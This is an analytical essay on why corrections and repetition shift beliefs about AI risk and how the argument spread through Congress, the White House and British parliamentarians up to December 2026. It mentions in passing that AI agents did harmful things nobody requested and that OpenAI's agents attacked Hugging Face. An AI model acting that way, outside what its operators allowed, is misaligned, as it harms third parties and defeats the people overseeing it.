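Corrections rarely remove every trace of a claim. In a well-known experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused it, and a later one withdraws this. When asked about the fire afterwards, many people still reason as if the materials had been there. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that they do so even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the **continued influence effect**.

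There are two main explanations for why people keep relying on a claim after a correction. One is that people dislike not knowing what caused an event, so they keep the withdrawn cause until they get a better one. The other is that a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, whereas remembering that it was false takes effort. Both may be true, and both suggest that a correction should say what really happened.

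Corrected claims about AI may persist on both sides of the debate about risk. In 2023 many news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The colonel who told the story then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Someone who read both reports may still feel that an AI has already done this. Similarly, a person who learns that OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment may go on citing it as a false alarm by the company.

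*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, found that corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33). But people who had read a false claim and its correction still differed considerably from people who had never read the claim (d between 0.75 and 1.06).

Corrections are probably less effective in public arguments than in experiments of this kind, because the experiments typically use invented events that nobody already has an opinion about.

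### Correct afterwards, warn beforehand, or state both sides?

Someone who expects an opposing claim can also respond to it before the audience hears it. In **inoculation**, the communicator warns people that a misleading argument is coming, shows them a weak version of it and explains what is wrong with it. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long inoculation protects against misinformation.

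In the first experiment, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. It lowered their average estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Among people who read an inoculation message first, the average estimate rose from 85% to 92%. Some participants saw the petition only after 8 or 29 days, and the protection had weakened by then. Reading the inoculation message again on day 8 seemed to help, although the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant.

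A third option is a **two-sided message**, which states an objection to the speaker's own position and answers it. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe of 107 studies with 20,111 participants, which found that two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones. Raising an objection without answering it tends to do worse than never mentioning it.

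| Method | Compared with | Effect at once (d) | Effect later (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after a false claim (Prike and colleagues) | No correction | 0.89 | 0.39 after a week |
| Written inoculation, read once (Maertens and colleagues) | No inoculation | 0.74 | 0.38 after 8 days, 0.28 after 29 |
| Written inoculation, read twice (Maertens and colleagues) | No inoculation | – | 0.48 after 29 days |
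| Inoculation through an online game (Maertens and colleagues) | No inoculation | 0.78 | 0.24 after 9 days (not significant) |
| Two-sided message | One-sided message | Roughly 0.2 | Seldom measured |

The number in the last row looks small because it compares two messages that may both work. That number, 0.2, is the typical effect of choosing one message format over another, and two-sided messages may well have a smaller advantage. The first two rows are not strictly comparable either, because Prike and colleagues tested the same people with and without corrections, while Maertens and colleagues compared different groups of people.

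In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19, with a warning before it, a correction after it, or neither. Both methods reduced agreement with the article, and corrections did slightly better. For instance, corrections lowered the share of people willing to pass the article on approvingly by about three percentage points more than warnings did. The warnings may have been at a disadvantage because they covered common misleading tactics in general. For conspiracy theories, a review cited in APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* found that warning people beforehand worked better.

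Inoculation also has problems outside the laboratory. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, found that it did little when people had to spot manipulation for themselves while scrolling. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that some videos made people slightly worse at recognising content that was not manipulative.

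That second problem matters for AI because many inoculation videos teach people to distrust emotional language. A sincere scientist who says that AI could kill their children uses such language, and so does a sincere critic describing the suicide of a teenager who had talked to a chatbot. An audience trained to see emotional language as a trick might dismiss both. Inoculation would presumably work about as well against sound arguments as against bad ones, so anyone who uses it needs to be right about which kind they are blocking.

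A two-sided message carries less of this risk because it presents the objection fairly. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, told 543 people in China that pregnant women should not have the flu vaccine, and then corrected the claim. People accepted the correction slightly more readily when it first acknowledged common worries about the vaccine. They also trusted it more when it came from the national health authority than from a chatbot, so chatbots may not resolve many disagreements about whether AI is dangerous.

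### How people become surer of what they already think

Two people with opposing views on AI risk can listen to the same podcast for six months, hear every claim rebutted, and both become more certain of their original views. Repetition alone is one possible reason. *The illusory certainty* combined three data sets from 247 people, who judged trivia statements true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Ten minutes after a first reading, they were 0.62 to 0.75 points more confident about repeated statements than about new ones. After a week, the difference had shrunk to 0.15 to 0.30 points.

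Repetition raised people's confidence most when they judged the statement true, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points after ten minutes, but it also raised confidence by 0.2 to 0.4 points when they judged it false. If this carries over to AI, another warning could make both people who think the danger is real and people who think it is hype surer of their views, without giving either group a new argument. But the evidence comes from trivia, and people may hold forecasts about AI for quite different reasons.

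People also harden their views by stating them. In experiments that James Downing, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer published in 1992, people's attitudes became more extreme after they expressed them several times. Brauer, Judd and a colleague later found that repeating one's view also helps to explain why group discussions push like-minded people further in the direction they already lean. This can happen without new evidence, so a columnist who makes the same argument in twelve columns may feel that they have more support for it than they do.

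Thinking of one's own reasons for a claim probably contributes. In the *Debunking* meta-analysis, corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim before reading the correction. A person who has defended a position in public has usually come up with many reasons for it.

People who argue about AI for a living are therefore the most at risk of becoming entrenched in their views. Ruth mostly listens, whereas her podcast's guests restate their positions every week, often to opponents who are doing the same. A debate can make both speakers more convinced of their positions even if it barely changes the audience's views. This would be useful to test, since some of those speakers advise governments or run AI companies.

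### Two exchanges, taken apart

Correction research covers false claims, but only parts of the argument about AI risk can be shown to be true or false today. The rest is forecasts that nobody can check yet and value judgments that experiments can't settle. The table separates these parts in two common exchanges, using typical versions of each position.

| Position | Checkable fact | Forecast | Value |
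|---|---|---|---|
| "AI risk is a distraction" | Extinction warnings have reduced attention to present harms | AI will not cause extinction | People who are suffering now should come first |
| Reply: "No, it isn't" | Attention to present harms has held up | AI could escape human control within years | Even a small chance of extinction deserves a response |
| "Superintelligence will kill everyone" | AI agents have already done harmful things that nobody requested | Somebody will build superintelligence and be unable to control it | No benefit is worth that risk |
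| Reply: "No, it won't" | Today's AI systems still depend on people to keep them running | Engineers will solve the safety problems as they arise | Benefits to people alive today justify some risk |

The charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is the easiest of the four to check. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make readers care noticeably less about present harms. The evidence about governments is less clear. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the 2023 extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British government's AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

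Some people have changed their minds about the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, wrote that he had been wrong about it. The paper's experiments did not persuade him, since he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. But his case shows that a committed participant in the debate can give up a factual claim without becoming worried about extinction.

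The same limit applies to any successful correction. A reader who accepts that warnings haven't crowded out other concerns can still think that extinction is a fantasy, or that helping people AI is harming today matters more. A campaigner who keeps sending that reader the same study is arguing for a point the reader already accepts.

The second exchange is mostly about forecasts. A fact-checker can correct the story of the drone, or a claim that AI agents have never attacked anyone's computers, but cannot label a prediction false when it is about a machine that does not exist.

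Replies to a forecast may still change minds. In the small AI Impacts poll, most people who read counterarguments lowered their estimates of the danger. A reply can include reasons and a probability. For example, a two-sided reply to the book's thesis might read, "Developers really do have trouble controlling their agents, and that could get worse. I put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, because I expect smaller failures to force better controls first." A supporter of the thesis could then explain why a small failure might not come first. Listeners would then know what the two disagree about, which they would not learn from repeated insults such as "doomer" and "shill".

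The effect of a rebuttal also depends on whether the audience has heard the claim before. In experiments by Prike and colleagues, correcting a claim that people had never heard made no difference a week later (d = 0.04). Anyone who follows AI news knows both of these exchanges well, so answering the claims for that audience makes sense. A speaker addressing people who have never heard the claim that AI risk is a distraction would gain little by bringing it up to deny it.

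### Is it fair to persuade people by repetition?

The case against repetition is that it makes false claims seem truer by about as much as it does true ones. If a person believes a claim because they have heard it ten times, the speaker has made it feel true without giving them a reason to believe it. The speaker's sincerity doesn't solve this, because people on both sides of the AI debate are sincere. Sincerity is even less of a safeguard if speakers become surer of their claims each time they repeat them.

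High stakes don't settle the matter either. Someone who expects extinction may feel entitled to use any technique that works, and someone who thinks that slowing AI will delay cures for cancer can reason the same way. Both would then be repeating slogans to the same listeners. If each side's repetition raised belief in its own claim equally, neither side would gain an advantage, and the public would end up more tired of the messages and more certain of its views.

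Never repeating anything would be worse, though. Corrections fade within weeks, and most of the public will miss or forget a true and important point that a speaker makes only once. In the inoculation experiments, people who read the message a second time remembered its content much better a month later (d = 0.74). That kind of repetition helps people remember a reason, which they can then examine and reject.

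A fair test of repetition is whether it would still work if the speaker told the audience the reason for it. Repeating a claim because people may have missed the evidence passes this test, but repeating it because it will start to feel true does not. Real campaigns do some of both, since hearing even a good argument again makes people believe it slightly more without giving them a new reason to.

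Speakers can reduce the share of belief that comes from repetition rather than argument by asking listeners to judge the claim for themselves. In experiments with trivia and product claims, this largely removed the effect of repetition. A podcast guest could ask Ruth to write down her own estimate, and what would change it, before giving theirs. Her estimate may rise less than it would after another frightening slogan, but more of the rise will come from the argument.

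## How do repeated arguments take hold among policymakers and parties?

Members of the public can keep their estimates of the danger from AI to themselves, but members of Congress have to vote on bills about it. Officials also hear arguments in ways that most of the public doesn't. Staff summarise them, lobbyists and campaigners bring them to meetings, witnesses repeat them at hearings, and party leaders signal which ones are welcome. Politicians may then repeat an argument they don't believe, or keep quiet about one they accept because their party disagrees. This makes it easier to show that an argument has spread among policymakers than that it has persuaded them.

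### How officials respond to evidence

Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from more junior colleagues. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied people like those colleagues. Its 400 participants, mostly recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, included about 84 policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and estimated again. Before seeing the results, policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite being less familiar with the programmes.

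An ideal reasoner who reads a study moves part of the way from the old estimate to the study's result. The fraction of the way is k = a / (a + b), where a is the variance of the old estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) and b is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's variance is 1, k is 0.5 and the official should move to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, k is 0.2 and the official should move only to 3.4.

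Participants paid too little attention to this difference in precision. They also changed their estimates more when a study beat their expectations than when it fell short. Together, the two biases could leave someone expecting almost 10% more from a programme than an ideal reasoner would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers. If officials treat claims about AI in the same way, rough guesses about catastrophe, whether alarming or reassuring, will influence them too much.

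*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, who could act on the evidence. They estimated the benefits of a programme for young children and then learned what a study had found. On average they revised their estimates towards the finding, but about a quarter made no change. They did not give good news more weight than bad news, so that bias may not be general.

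In a second experiment, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials had shown to work. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending the letters. Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them, but only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the figure by roughly four points.

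One briefing can evidently change policy for more than a year without being repeated. But reminder letters are cheap and few people oppose them. A law that lets the government block AI models would be costly for some companies, and nobody can run a trial to show that it prevents a catastrophe. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

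### Politicians misjudge what voters want

Politicians also respond to what they think their constituents believe, but they often misjudge it. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) analysed 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one.

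Politicians probably misjudge their constituents' opinions because they hear from an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. This evidence is correlational, but a hypothetical example shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose 300,000 adults in a district want AI regulated and 200,000 do not. If one in 10,000 supporters phones the office and one in 1,000 opponents does, the staff will take 30 calls for regulation and 200 against.

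Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single opinion poll, changed how legislators voted. In one of them, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole found that calls made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Repetition probably worked here by making the bill look popular, which could sway legislators even if they found the argument no truer. Similarly, one repeated comment made an opinion seem more popular to students judging what New Jersey homeowners wanted.

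Politicians who don't hear from voters may assume that voters agree with them. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a researcher described a persistent "false consensus effect" in which elites think the public shares their beliefs. A representative who finds talk of extinction silly could easily assume that a constituent who has never written in finds it silly too.

### Do voters take their view of AI from their party?

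Politicians also influence voters through **elite cues**, which are signals from party leaders that voters use to decide what to think. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged welfare proposals largely by which party supported them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope later tested this on issues where Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Many Republicans became more supportive of a policy, whether liberal or conservative, when told that Trump backed it.

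If cues from party leaders shape opinion on AI, supporters of the two parties should hold similar views until their leaders disagree, and then move apart. Their views did start out similar. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup reported the same year that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed.

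A gap has since appeared in YouGov's polls on extinction, as worry rose among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Cues from politicians may have contributed, but the pattern doesn't quite fit. If conservatives were following Trump, their worry should have fallen, unless the year's incidents were pushing it up at the same time. Some of the rise among liberals also probably came before Trump began calling the danger a hoax in September.

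Many Republican voters disagree with Trump's harshest statements on regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. If about 30% of respondents were Republicans, at least 53% of those Republicans must have agreed, even if every other respondent did. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac figure of 91% in favour of safety guardrails. By the same arithmetic, at least 70% of Republicans were in favour.

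Republican politicians were also sending mixed signals. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the day after Trump's "hoax" post, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A Republican voter could have followed either Hawley or Trump and still been loyal to the party.

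### Has AI followed the issue-attention cycle?

Parties have more reason to take a position while the public is paying attention, and attention rarely lasts. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an **issue-attention cycle** with five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. An event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
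4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Concern about extinction from AI loosely followed this course, with alarm in 2023, a dip in 2024 and a revival by 2026. But the stages don't always arrive in order or take years. Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development appeared on a Saturday in September 2026, and by Monday morning share prices had fallen on the prospect of fewer data centres being built, ABC News reported.

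Downs's issue-attention cycle has no fixed length, so almost any rise and fall in attention will fit it. More usefully, Downs observed that organisations created while people are alarmed can outlast the alarm. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute was still testing models three years later under a new name.

Attention does not guarantee legislation, however. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, in the middle of the most intense week of warnings so far.

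### Two arguments in Congress

Two arguments dominate the debate in Washington. One is that people could lose control of AI, and the other is that the United States must stay ahead of China. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made both. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he proposed an agency that would license powerful AI models. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework that September that included licensing.

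In May 2025, Altman told another Senate hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", that requiring government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The White House called its AI plan that July "Winning the Race". In September 2026, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Familiarity is a poor explanation for these changes, because Altman had known both arguments for years. A better explanation is that OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before his September statement.

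Politicians can also combine the arguments about catastrophic risk and national leadership in AI. On 23 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte said it would both protect Americans "from catastrophic risk" and keep the country "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Supporters of regulation had adopted part of their opponents' case, which probably made the bill easier for other Republicans to defend.

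### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump is the best-documented example of a politician changing position on AI risk during 2026. The full sequence of his statements is more complicated than the usual summary, which is that he called the danger a hoax in September and accepted guardrails in November.

On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" post, Trump told reporters, "We can put up guardrails", while complaining that people were raising "things that won't happen". In *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) also quote him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) counts the next day's posts as the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for safety rules. Trump also phoned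 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast recording, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump announced an accord with AI company leaders that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", called the risks manageable and seemed open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He added that regulation must not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

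On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". News outlets differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The first version mainly rejects international rules, while the second would also rule out strong American ones.

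Trump's policy changed less than these words suggest. In the same series of posts that used the word "hoax", he boasted that the administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had already temporarily banned one of the company's models. The description of the danger changed most, from something that would not happen to something that needed managing.

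The argument about China, by contrast, stayed the same throughout. It may have lasted so well because it is compatible with almost any view of the danger. Someone who accepts that AI is risky can still think Chinese AI would be riskier, so a politician can stop calling the danger a hoax without giving up the main reason for opposing strict rules.

### The bills of December 2026

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders later declared AI a national emergency and again called for a ban and for a pause on advanced AI, Newsweek reported.

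By 4 December, there were also three less drastic proposals. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Main backers | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
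| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In July, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

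The case for taking loss of control seriously has therefore moved from open letters into draft law, which shows that it has taken hold among the people who write bills. A majority of Congress may not accept it, and most of the named backers in December were Democrats.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

In Britain, ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, has tried to persuade legislators one at a time. It began briefing parliamentarians privately in late 2024. It says it had met more than 70 by May 2025 and found that few knew much about the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

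As in Brazil, a short meeting seems to have been enough to get some politicians to act. However, ControlAI did not choose at random whom to brief, and politicians who agree to meet may already be sympathetic. Signing a statement is also easy. At the end of 2025, the British government had still not introduced the AI legislation it had promised the year before. If ControlAI randomly chose which of 200 parliamentarians to invite first, it could compare their speeches and questions with those of the others a year later.

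### What money and volume buy

American campaigners face much better-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On those two figures alone, opponents of strict rules had more than five times as much funding, though the money on both sides came largely from AI developers and investors.

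Election spending is a poor measure of how often people hear an argument. Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on adverts that did not mention cryptocurrency and so could not make voters more familiar with the industry's arguments. Such adverts can still show politicians that opposing the industry might hurt their chances of election, and politicians who see this may vote differently without changing their beliefs about the technology.

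Nobody seems to have counted how many times legislators hear each argument about AI. Many people are certainly making the safety case too. In September, more than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had set off that month's alarm, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others claimed that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups. Coxon denied it. Sacks was in effect disputing that the warnings came from independent sources.

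Research on lobbying suggests that money buys access more reliably than it buys laws. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew that the attendees were donors. But Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources had only a slight advantage. On most of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

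The legislative process favours whichever side wants to leave things as they are. A frontier AI bill has to get through committee, pass both chambers and win the president's approval, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Replies to AI warnings can therefore succeed in Congress even if they persuade fewer people than the warnings do.

### Repetition, or everything else that happened?

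The September warnings may have worn down Trump's resistance by November. The timing fits, but several other causes are at least as plausible.

The most obvious explanation is the election. Five days before the interview was broadcast, Republicans lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Trump would need Democratic votes to pass anything in the new Congress, and that alone may explain an offer to work with Democrats. The election result cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Trump announced the accord with AI companies five weeks before polling day. Worry about losing might still have influenced the accord.

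The companies are another possible cause. Once they had agreed to reviews of their own technology, Trump gave up little by accepting some guardrails. The attack on Hugging Face probably mattered too, but it happened two months before the "hoax" post, so it did not change Trump's public position quickly.

Repetition has the weakest evidence of these explanations. The warnings were most frequent in the week when Trump rejected them most angrily. They might have had a delayed effect, but we can't distinguish it in the record from the effects of the election, the accord and the incidents.

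Repetition may have mattered more to the bills. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the 1970s, found that specialists repeat their proposals for years before anyone acts on them, a process he called "softening up". Colleagues get used to an idea that once sounded extreme, so it is already familiar when a crisis or an election creates an opening. Licensing for AI fits this account well. Altman suggested it in May 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal put it in their framework that September, and Schiff's bill contained a version of it three years later.

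On this account, repetition could affect the law without making any legislator more certain that AI is dangerous. But Kingdon's evidence comes from interviews and case studies, and Schiff's staff might have thought of licensing anyway, since governments already license medicines and nuclear plants. A simple way to find out would be to compare the wording of the December bills with the 2023 framework and ask the staff who drafted the bills where each provision came from.
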